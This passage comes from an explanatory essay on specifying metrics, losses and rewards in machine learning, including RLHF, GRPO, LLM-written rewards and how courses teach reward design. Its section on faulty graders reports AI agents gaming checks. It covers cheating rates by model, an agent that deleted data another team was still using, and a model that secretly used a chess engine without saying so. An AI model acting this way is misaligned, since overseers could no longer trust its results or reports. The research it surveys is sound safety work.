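
At least 75% of the experts had to agree on each part of the flowchart, and in the final round no more than 7% disagreed with any part. The advice is therefore widely acceptable to specialists, but as Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge, there is no known best metric to check it against.

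### The case for conventional metrics

The same experts kept several conventions, recommending the Dice coefficient or intersection over union (IoU) as the default for outlining structures and the AUROC as a default for classifying images. Choosing between Dice and IoU by habit is mostly harmless. If $D$ is the Dice coefficient, IoU equals $D/(2-D)$, so the two metrics always rank programs in the same order on any single image. Marie and colleagues likewise accept that BLEU is a valid metric when researchers use it properly.

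A shared metric also makes results comparable and stops researchers from choosing whichever metric makes their system look best. If two systems are equally good and a researcher tries five unrelated metrics, the chance that their system wins on at least one is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. Real metrics tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

This defence works only if everyone calculates the metric the same way. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the translation papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers. Marie and colleagues showed that the BLEU score of a single set of translations could rise from 25.5 to 27.8 depending on how they prepared the text, a difference twice as large as the lead that put NiuTrans first.

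Many practitioners also lack the authority to choose. Reviewers may insist on BLEU, and one in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only a rival metric. An interviewee in Guerdan and colleagues' study had combined several outcomes into a measure of student engagement, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. The interviewee went back to a single outcome they regarded as "hard data". At CarCorp, the data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, but they couldn't make the dealers share them.

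Comparability matters much more to researchers who are ranking methods than to a hospital deciding which patients should get a nurse. Someone who can't change the target or the main metric can often report a second measure alongside it. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results that the hospital already had on file to expose the fault in the patient-ranking algorithm.

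## Teaching and writing objectives for language models

Developers of a chatbot have to create its objective, because no existing record shows which answers people would find helpful, and so no database column can serve as an approximate target. They write automatic graders, instructions for the people who compare answers, *rubrics* that list what a good answer should contain, and *behaviour specifications* that describe how the model should act. A second model often learns the reward from this material, so nobody writes the reward itself as a formula.

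Language models need further training objectives because they first learn only to continue text. In the later stages of training, known as *post-training*, developers train a model to imitate example answers, to give answers that people prefer, and to solve problems whose answers a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the first stage of training, gives George W. Bush's name, then drifts into an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

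### Learning a reward from comparisons

To teach a model what people prefer, developers collect prompts and have a model write two answers to each. A rater reads both and picks the better one. The developers choose the prompts, the raters and the instructions, and all of these affect the objective. Raters told to put accuracy before tone will make different choices from raters who pick the answer they would rather receive.

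The next step turns the choices into scores. It usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They assumed that each option has a score, and that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x, A)$ is the score of answer A. With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. The scores come from a *reward model*, usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number. Training adjusts its internal numbers $\phi$ to minimise the average, over all the comparisons, of

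$$\ell(\phi) = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(x,\,y_w) - r_\phi(x,\,y_l))}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. This is two-class cross-entropy again, applied to the gap between two scores.

The formula measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a polite answer to a curt one with the same content, which fits a lead of $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9 points. Suppose only 75% prefer an answer with the right dose of a medicine to one with a dangerous dose, because the other raters miss the mistake or guess. That fits a lead of $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.1 points. If the effects of tone and accuracy add up, and the raters never had to choose between them, the reward model will score a polite answer with a dangerous dose 1.8 points above a curt answer with the right one.

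With Bishop's loss matrix, someone could simply enter a large number for the wrong dose. Developers who use comparisons have to get the same effect indirectly, by rewriting the instructions, hiring raters who know medicine, or recording how strongly each rater prefers an answer. (Lambert's book includes a variant of the loss for this last kind of data.)

### The penalty for drifting

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because this reward is only a proxy, developers also charge the model for moving away from its starting point. WalkingLabs' *Reward Functions*, part of an open online course on reinforcement learning, gives the standard objective:

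$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_\phi(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The *KL divergence*, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

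The best policy for a single prompt is the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a sound answer 99% of the time and a flattering but empty one 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the empty answer 2 points higher. The table shows how often the trained model would give the empty answer.

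| Value of β | Share of empty answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 99.6% |

A large $\beta$ looks much safer here because the reward model is wrong to prefer the rare answer. If it were right, the percentages would be the same, and a large $\beta$ would block nearly all of the improvement. WalkingLabs explains that too small a value can produce high-scoring but absurd answers, while too large a value leaves the model almost unchanged. So developers need to know roughly how far to trust the reward model before they can choose $\beta$ well.

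Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They still have to choose the prompts, the raters, the instructions and $\beta$.

### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker that compares an answer with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. In one popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. If $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, training strengthens or weakens that answer in proportion to

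$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If three of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

People still decide which problems to include, which tests the code must pass, and whether the checker accepts "0.5" when the solution says "1/2". WalkingLabs suggests that comparing answers within a group naturally reduces over-optimisation of a reward model, but this does not protect against a faulty checker. GRPO reinforces a successful cheat more strongly the rarer it is. If seven honest attempts fail and one passes by copying the results the tests expect, the cheating answer gets +2.65, about twice the boost that a correct answer got in the first example.

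Many questions have no known solution to check answers against. For these, developers can write a rubric for each prompt and have another language model judge which items an answer covers. Weighting these items raises the same issue as choosing the values in a table of losses. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising an emergency call and 1 point for each of eight other details. An answer with all eight details but no mention of an emergency would score 8, while one that only says to call an ambulance would score 5.

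### What current teaching covers

Lambert's book covers these choices at far greater length than older textbooks cover rewards. The table groups the 203 pages of main text in the September 2026 edition by subject.

| Subject | Pages | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, including reasoning and regularisation | 87 | 43% |
| Reward models | 17 | 8% |
| What preferences are, preference data, rubrics and model specifications | about 25 | 12% |
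| Over-optimisation and evaluation | 17 | 8% |

The other pages cover history, background, synthetic data, software tools and model character. Some of the synthetic data material concerns feedback from AI raters, so 12% is probably slightly too low for the share on writing and collecting the objective. Lambert's chapters on methods are about three and a half times as long as the material on the objective, while in Sutton and Barto the ratio is nearly 60. One likely reason for the difference is that preference-based training requires obtaining preferences first, whereas a student of classical reinforcement learning can download an environment with the reward already defined.

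The practical work is less balanced. Lambert suggests experiments on fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning, direct alignment, rejection sampling (keeping only a model's best-scoring answers for further training) and distillation (training one model on another's output). He suggests none in his chapters on preferences, preference data, over-optimisation and evaluation. Readers can therefore practise fitting a reward model, but have to invent their own exercise in writing instructions for raters. The companion course has a similar emphasis. The five lectures listed in Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cover chapters 1 to 7 and 9, leaving out the chapter on preference data, though another of his lectures covers over-optimisation.

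Stanford CS336 teaches students to build a language model from scratch. In spring 2026, 11 of its 19 sessions covered the basics, architectures, hardware, scaling and running models efficiently. Two covered training data, two post-training and one evaluation. No session has preference guidelines or grader design in its title, although the post-training lectures presumably mention them.

The course also supplies most of what students would need to specify. In the fifth and last assignment, they train a model to solve mathematics problems. Stanford CS336's handout for an earlier version has them use "verified rewards", so the known solutions determine what counts as success. An optional part covers safety training, for which the course provides four test sets and a configuration in which a Llama model judges the answers against a reference. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026)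 is a modified version of the exercise. Supplying the grader makes sense in a course about implementation, because a student whose model fails to improve needs to know that the fault lies in the code. But it means students can finish the course without writing a grader and watching a model exploit it.

The WalkingLabs course focuses on the objective in its section on rewards, after sections on estimating values and collecting data. The section compares three reward rules for the same small grid, one of which can give more reward for looping than for finishing. The course then covers eight ways of combining or generating rewards, and also teaches potential-based shaping. In one example, a simulated humanoid is penalised for joint effort, and raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.003 can turn a stable jog into a staggering fall. The examples are useful practice in thinking about consequences,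 but most deal with how to balance terms that somebody has already chosen.

### What faulty graders lead to

The US standards agency NIST tells developers to design training tasks carefully so that models don't learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

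The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
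| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

So the same badly specified task may do little harm with one model and a lot with another. Cheating rates also vary widely within companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences are less meaningful because the margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

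Some scenarios involve tampering with a scorer. In others, as in the boat race, the stated goal leaves something out. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using.

These rates describe finished models, so they can't show which developers wrote better graders. A low rate could equally come from training that specifically discourages cheating. Rates also depend heavily on the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding test.

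The wording of a task can matter as much as its grader. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra didn't use the engine in any of the next five games, and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but if the model had still been using the engine half the time, a run of five without it would happen only about 3% of the time. The original instructions left out a requirement that the test's designer had probably thought was obvious. (Keeping quiet about the engine is harder to excuse.)

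In another experiment, Vaid (2026) made the tests sound like the whole objective by telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). In the first round, before agents had any teammates' submissions to copy, 33% cheated.

Developers can add a second grader to look for cheating, but then they have to specify that one too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, while extra hidden tests helped very little. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human and model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect.

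### When language models write the rewards

If people are bad at writing rewards, language models could do it for them. Usually, a model reads a task description and often the simulator's code, then writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each one, evaluates the agents, and returns the results to the model so it can revise its best reward. In one round of Eureka, one such method, the model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

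*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an October study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, presents a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such methods. It states their common aim as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward, $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the agent trained on it, and $F$ is the *fitness*, the number the designer uses to judge the agent. This formulation goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto, who also devised the Hungry Thirsty task. As in the older searches that Sutton and Barto describe, someone still has to supply $F$, or a substitute such as a vision model that rates the agent's behavior.

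BIRD represents 14 published methods in a common format. The researchers compared six of them on simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards and most searches training 40 agents. One method, REvolve, did best overall, and the others were surprisingly similar. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, including many of their own, and only four clearly helped:

- judging rewards by task success;
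- giving the model its feedback as a summary;
- showing it the last four turns of its work;
- evaluating each agent at the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward.

The researchers tried 24 configurations of their reward-design method, using a benchmark score as a guide, then combined a few simple choices into a version that beat REvolve.

The searches didn't work by gradually discovering the reward that came with each task. For four methods on ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between the model's reward and the task's original one, ignoring differences due to shaping. From the first round to the last, the model's reward moved significantly closer in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and further away in 10. Closeness also barely predicted how well the agent performed. This fits Booth and colleagues' proposal to separate the reward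 that specifies a task from the one that helps an algorithm learn it, since the searches seem to be good at producing the second kind.

A high score didn't always mean good behaviour, however. Two of the study's authors watched recordings of the agents and rated whether each had completed its task and how natural it looked. Of 67 agents trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, 9 earned more than 75% of the standard reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. It isn't ideal that the only two raters also wrote the paper. But the researchers also hand-programmed robots to hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. This is stronger evidence that the reward was faulty, because it hardly depends on anyone's idea of a natural walk.

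In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent scored well by the standard reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

Automation could therefore do a large part of the job, but not all of it. Participant P25's reward kept an agent at the water forever. That reward would have failed quickly in a search that trained agents in every layout and counted the steps without hunger. The search could have fixed this mistake because the true metric was right and the error was in the reward. A search would not have helped the patient-ranking algorithm if the true metric, $F$, had been accuracy in predicting costs.

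People must still decide what $F$ should be and check whether it agrees with the results, which may be no easier than writing rewards. The two raters agreed fairly closely about whether an agent had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less about naturalness (0.54). Their ratings of completion matched the benchmark scores well for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). The researchers think this is partly because some important quantities, such as force, are hard to see in a video. They also found that a vision model had scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and that some task descriptions were inaccurate. A person had to notice both problems.

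The study covers only simulated robots. It also didn't systematically vary the language model, so a more capable model might point out such problems itself. For now, a designer who wants to rule out the painful scratch has to know that force matters, measure it, and include a limit on it in $F$ before the search begins.

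## Whether teaching causes these habits

People trained in machine learning often write faulty rewards and settle for convenient targets, but they might have done the same without training. Courses may create bad intuitions, because students who do dozens of exercises with the objective supplied come to see it as part of the problem rather than as a choice. Students may instead arrive with bad intuitions, such as thinking of a reward as praise for the latest action, and courses may fail to correct them. Or courses may matter little, because employers, deadlines, software and the available data largely determine what people do.

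These explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | After a standard course | After a course on specification | After a change in tools or incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses create bad intuitions | More mistakes than before | Fewer mistakes than after a standard course | Little change |
| Courses fail to correct existing intuitions | About as many mistakes as before | Fewer mistakes | Little change |
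| Courses matter little | About as many mistakes as before | About as many mistakes | Fewer mistakes |

Scoring states one at a time and predicting whatever the database happens to contain are different habits and may have different causes, so more than one explanation could be right.

### What practitioners say about their courses

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West African countries. All of them worked on systems, such as cancer detection and landslide warnings, whose mistakes could hurt people. They said AI courses used small, clean, ready-made datasets and left them unprepared for real projects, where 74% of them had to collect data from scratch. A healthcare practitioner in West Africa said training focused on models and tools and rarely covered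 cleaning data. An American academic said computer scientists never learn to think about data collection.

This is direct testimony that courses leave a gap, but the gap concerns data, so it applies to objectives partly by analogy. A clean dataset and a ready-made reward both spare students a decision they will later have to make at work. The two subjects also overlap, since the missing topics included defining a dataset and designing labelling tasks, and a label is usually the target variable. In one Indian project, patrollers disputed a deployed model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the team learned that most poaching attacks weren't in the data. The model had learned to predict recorded poaching, which was a poor proxy for actual poaching.

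Most of the American practitioners interviewed had specialised in AI at graduate school, while most of the others had taught themselves after a computer science degree. Sambasivan and colleagues counted how many had run into trouble when a system had to work in messy physical conditions, a problem they attribute partly to practitioners' lack of training with real data. It had happened to 10 of the 16 in the American group, 13 of the 23 in the Indian group and 6 of the 14 in the African group. Graduate study therefore gave no obvious protection. However, the groups were small and worked under very different conditions, and the self-taught practitioners may well have learned from the same clean datasets.

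People who describe a gap in their education may mean that it left something out, not that it taught them something false. The interviews fit the idea that courses fail to correct existing intuitions at least as well as the idea that courses create bad ones. Telling the two apart requires looking at people who haven't taken a course.

### How people without training give rewards

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied people who trained agents by watching them and pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight people teaching an agent to play Tetris gave more reward than punishment even though their agents played terribly.

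Generous praise does no harm if the agent maximizes only the next reward. But an agent that maximizes total reward over time may collect more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal, as happened with the simple shaping bonus. Knox and Stone call a loop that adds reward on each pass a *positive circuit*.

To see how often people create these loops, they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to teach a simulated robot to find water on a 30-square grid as fast as possible. They randomly assigned each participant's robot one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1, which set how much weight it put on later rewards. Of the 42 people whose data they kept, 35 gave rewards that contained at least one positive circuit. Robots with low discount factors did well, and success fell as the discount factor rose.

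The participants did adapt to some extent. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer of a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 said that only the punishment key seemed to work. But across all conditions, half of those who mostly punished their robots still created a positive circuit.

Booth and colleagues connect this result with their own experiment, in which most of the trained participants judged how good each state was without considering how rewards add up. Participant P25's agent was also in a positive circuit and would stay at the water forever. If people without training make this mistake, courses can't be its only source. This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that courses create the habit, and it suggests that they leave an existing habit in place.

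The comparison is far from exact, though. Knox and Stone's participants reacted to a moving robot and didn't know the numerical values of their key presses, while Booth's participants chose four numbers in advance. Neither experiment included both trained and untrained people, so a course could still strengthen or weaken the habit. It would also help if other research groups repeated the work, since Knox and Stone co-wrote both studies.

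### Advice and example

Reward shaping is harder to explain as a failure to teach, because the best-known textbook warns against rewarding subgoals. Nearly all of Booth's participants shaped their rewards anyway. If courses created this habit, they did so despite the textbook's advice.

Courses and textbooks could have taught these habits by example. A student who reads one page of advice and then spends weeks on environments such as Lunar Lander sees shaped rewards far more often than warnings about them. But people with no background in AI also added unnecessary scores when they wrote rewards for videos of robots, so a course may encourage shaping but evidently isn't needed for people to think of it.

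Some of what practitioners know has no clear source. Booth and colleagues list folklore among their participants' strategies, alongside intuition, trial and error, hypotheses, random choice and reasoning. One participant, P25, had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important". This is often true, since very large rewards can stop some algorithms from learning. Another, P27, tried to reason about reward scaling and decided that the factor must be very large because the agent might rarely find food.

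Folklore of this kind presumably comes from colleagues, online forums and other people's code. A rule such as "scale your rewards" can improve training without helping to judge whether the reward describes the right task. Courses may not have created such rules, but a course that taught practical reward design would give students something better to rely on.

### Incentives, tools and colleagues

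One rival explanation for shaping is that it often works, because *sparse* rewards, which arrive only on success, are hard to learn from. If an agent needs ten correct moves in a row and picks each one at random from four options, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Someone who has watched such an agent fail for a week has good reason to add intermediate rewards next time.

Booth's participants didn't need to shape their rewards on such an easy problem, but they may have been following a habit that makes sense on harder ones. If so, experience with algorithms, rather than lectures, would be the main cause of shaping. That doesn't explain why so many of the shaped rewards were wrong, since a designer can add hints without changing the best policy.

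Career incentives better explain the neglect of data and targets. Sambasivan's interviewees said that work on models led to publications, prestige and jobs, while work on data was hard to track and brought little recognition. Clients expected "magic" from AI, and some practitioners tuned a model's performance for demonstrations in response. When the interviewees had no good way to detect problems with their data, they fell back on accuracy, precision or the F1 score, which measure the performance of the whole system.

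Booth's participants mostly didn't face these pressures when they wrote their rewards. They had no client or reviewer to please, and their bonus depended on the true task metric. About half still submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout. The $10 bonus was a weak incentive and the one-hour deadline was tight, but pressure from employers can't fully explain mistakes that people also make without an employer.

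Tools can matter more than either courses or incentives. Knox and Stone repeated their grid experiment with software that sent the robot back to the start when it reached the water, instead of ending the task, so that it could go on collecting rewards. With 107 new participants, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 now had the highest rate of full success, although the difference from robots with lower discount factors was too small to be reliable. The researchers had changed the learning problem so that ordinary human praise did less damage, without teaching anyone to give better rewards.

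The division of labour at work can also keep people from questioning an objective. The data scientists at CarCorp wanted to use dealers' decisions as their target but had no power to obtain them. Sambasivan and colleagues found that domain experts, such as doctors or wildlife patrollers, mostly helped to collect data or fix problems and rarely took part throughout a project. Practitioners therefore had to decide which data to discard or correct in subjects they didn't fully understand. A better course couldn't have given them access to an expert, though it might have taught them to ask for help.

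### Learning on the job

Practitioners also continue to learn after university. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed training for them, across 16 organisations, for *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*. "Responsible AI" here means work on the harms and fairness of AI systems, which includes some questions about objectives. Few participants had learned about ethics in computer science courses. Most had learned on the job, by searching for material, following people on social media or asking colleagues.

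The trainers wanted to teach people to think critically about a system's effects, preferably in small-group discussions, but their employers wanted short courses that could reach many staff. One trainer needed an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour, and another considered a five-minute video. Many practitioners also wanted definite instructions they could apply immediately.

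Workplace training often has the same weakness as university exercises. Some trainers presented fairness as an optimisation problem because engineers are comfortable with those. Technical skills were also easier to assess. A trainer can check whether someone has calculated an error rate correctly for each group, but it's much harder to judge their reasons for caring about it. Practitioners who pick up these habits at work may therefore still have been taught them, because companies teach too.

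One trainer said that engineers may know that bias exists but be unable to discuss with their colleagues which target variable to choose and what values the choice implies. Madaio and colleagues also suggest that computer science's preference for dividing systems into separate modules may encourage people to treat such questions as somebody else's job. If so, the division of labour, which seems to be a rival explanation for these habits, is partly a result of education.

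These findings can't show how common any of this is. The practitioners all had some experience with responsible AI, 35 of the 40 interviewees were in the United States, and the researchers all worked for a large technology company when they did the study.

### Studies of what students believe

The most direct evidence would be a study measuring what students believe about losses or rewards before and after a course. A brief search found no such study, and none comparing the beliefs of students who took different courses, though either may exist.

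Learning a concept can evidently create new errors. In *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) collected examples from their own teaching of what students get wrong about overfitting and how to prevent it. They also describe programming mistakes that people commonly confuse with overfitting, which only someone who has heard of overfitting can do. But they don't measure how often these errors occur, and their examples don't concern the choice of an objective.

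The closest experiment is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025). It tested whether brief teaching could change how people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour. In the main task, a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. One way to compare clips is to add up the points in each. The other also considers where the vehicle ends up:

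$$\text{change in prospects} = \text{points in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest average number of points the vehicle could still earn from position $s$. Suppose the destination is five moves away, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none.

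| Clip | Points in the clip | Best possible points afterwards | Change in prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins, moving away | −1 | 42 | −4 |
| Moves towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 0 |

Adding up the points favours the detour, even though looking ahead would favour the direct route. Many badly written rewards are short-sighted in much the same way.

The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of these methods or neither, with ten people in each group. Those who learned a method practised it with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Both taught groups followed their method more closely than the untaught group did. This shows that brief instruction can change how people judge behaviour, at least for the rest of the session.

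In a further experiment, people learned a method with the delivery vehicle and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Those taught the short-sighted method, adding up points, still used it more than the untaught group, but those taught to look ahead did so no more than the untaught group. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to teach reward design. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder method and then switching to a new task tired people out. Participants who had learned that method reported more trouble concentrating and following it.

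In another version, the software also displayed either the points or the loss in prospects for each clip. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever one they saw. Rewording the question also helped in some settings. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that people's comparisons fit the far-sighted method better than the sum of points. Ordinary people may therefore look ahead naturally when they compare two routes, and stop when the software has them score one action or state at a time.

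This experiment comes close to testing whether teaching can correct short-sighted judgments, but its participants didn't write reward functions. It also had no delayed test, so the effect may have disappeared by the next day.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would take a standard reinforcement learning course with a few extra hours on objective specification. The second would take the same course with an equal number of extra hours on algorithms. The third would take no course until the experiment ended. Only by comparing the other groups with these untrained people could researchers tell whether a standard course makes people's intuitions worse or leaves them unchanged.

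The specification module could draw on Knox's lecture, which covers how to find faults in a reward and how shaping and discounting can introduce them. As an exercise, students could follow the workflow Shi and Knox propose, which derives the terms of the reward from the designer's objectives.

Every participant would write rewards for several small tasks before and after the course. Each task would come with a plain description of success, and a computer would calculate the best policy for each reward in every possible layout, as Booth and colleagues did. Marking would then be automatic and wouldn't depend on a learning algorithm. Half of the participants would start with one set of tasks and half with another, so that an easier second test doesn't look like progress. Participants would also predict what an agent would do under their reward. This would help distinguish those who don't understand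 the reward's effects from those who expect a bad result and submit the reward anyway.

Several months later, the participants would take a test on an unfamiliar task, without a reminder of the module. This time the software would offer a ready-made reward that looks plausible but contains a fault. The test would show whether people check an objective when nobody has told them to, which matters more at work than whether they can write one in an exam. Researchers could add a similar question about prediction, in which the most convenient column to predict is a poor proxy for the stated goal.

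The researchers could test the influence of tools by giving a random half of each group a program that displays the best policy for any reward the user enters. Muslimani and colleagues have already compared kinds of assistance by having the same practitioners choose rewards under three conditions. If the program helps everyone equally and the module makes no difference, teachers should probably spend less time on lectures and more on better software. If the module helps only people who also have the program, students need both the module and the program.

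The experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones. Suppose 47% of people write a valid reward after the standard course, as in Booth's study, and the module raises this to 67%. Researchers would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If a third of them dropped out before the delayed test, they would need to start with about 143 per group, or roughly 430 in total. Several universities together could recruit that many, and giving each person several tasks would reduce the number required.

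Even a clear result wouldn't show that the module changes what people do under pressure from clients and managers. To test that, researchers could use the short courses that companies already run for large numbers of staff. A company could randomly choose which teams take a specification course first, then compare how often trained and untrained teams question or change the target of their next project.

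## Specification skills that standard teaching leaves out

Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many reinforcement learning researchers have never had to specify a reward, because they report results on benchmarks that come with one. Anyone who builds a system for a real application has to specify one, which takes skills that most courses give little practice in. Most of these skills require only arithmetic, and a few courses teach some of them. Many of the examples below concern self-driving cars, because researchers have examined their rewards unusually closely.

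### Finding out what people want

Shi and Knox suggest that a designer write down every objective that comes to mind, ask why each one matters, and then ask the same about each answer. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, while "avoid tolls" is a way of saving money. A designer who then rewards saving time lets the car drive through roadworks when that is quicker. The idea comes from Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who advised people to decide what they value before looking at their options.

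The answers depend on whom the designer asks. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, include regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and local residents among the people with a stake in how a car drives. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, give an example of something passengers might never mention. At a four-way stop, a fleet of cars might respond only to the distance to other vehicles, and not to drivers' hand gestures or where pedestrians are looking, so everyone else on the road would have to adapt to the fleet.

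People also have to say how much one objective matters compared with another. Few can give a number immediately, so Shi and Knox propose having them choose between hypothetical trips. Suppose a passenger values an hour at somewhere between $0 and $64. The designer asks whether they would pay $32 to save an hour, then asks about $16 or $48 depending on the answer. Six such questions narrow the range to $1. With several objectives, an algorithm picks each question to rule out a large share of the remaining possibilities, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of objectives. This mathematical guarantee assumes people answer consistently, and Shi and Knox haven't tried the method on users.

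Designers can also express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, a micromort, which Russell and Norvig use in their exercises to mean a one-in-a-million chance of death, costs $11.60. A designer can then add crash risk to fuel and time without inventing weights, but someone still has to assign a dollar value to outcomes such as frightening a passenger.

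### Checking that a proxy measures it

One way to test a proxy is to invent two behaviours that get the same score and ask whether people would care which one they got. Knox and colleagues do this for the share of the route that a car completes, an obvious measure of progress. They compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50%, but the researchers would certainly prefer the second.

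Shi and Knox offer remedies for common problems with proxies. If nothing measures an objective, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If an agent could game one proxy, the designer can use several, chosen so that gaming them all would require roughly the right behaviour. They suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but this example needs more testing, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian may register a higher peak than one that hits them.

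The best evidence that such checks work comes from medicine. Comparing patients' predicted costs with their health exposed the fault in the patient-ranking algorithm, and changing the algorithm's target removed most of the disparity. But the researchers who made that comparison already suspected a problem, so this doesn't show that a course could teach other people to look for one.

### Comparing outcomes before choosing numbers

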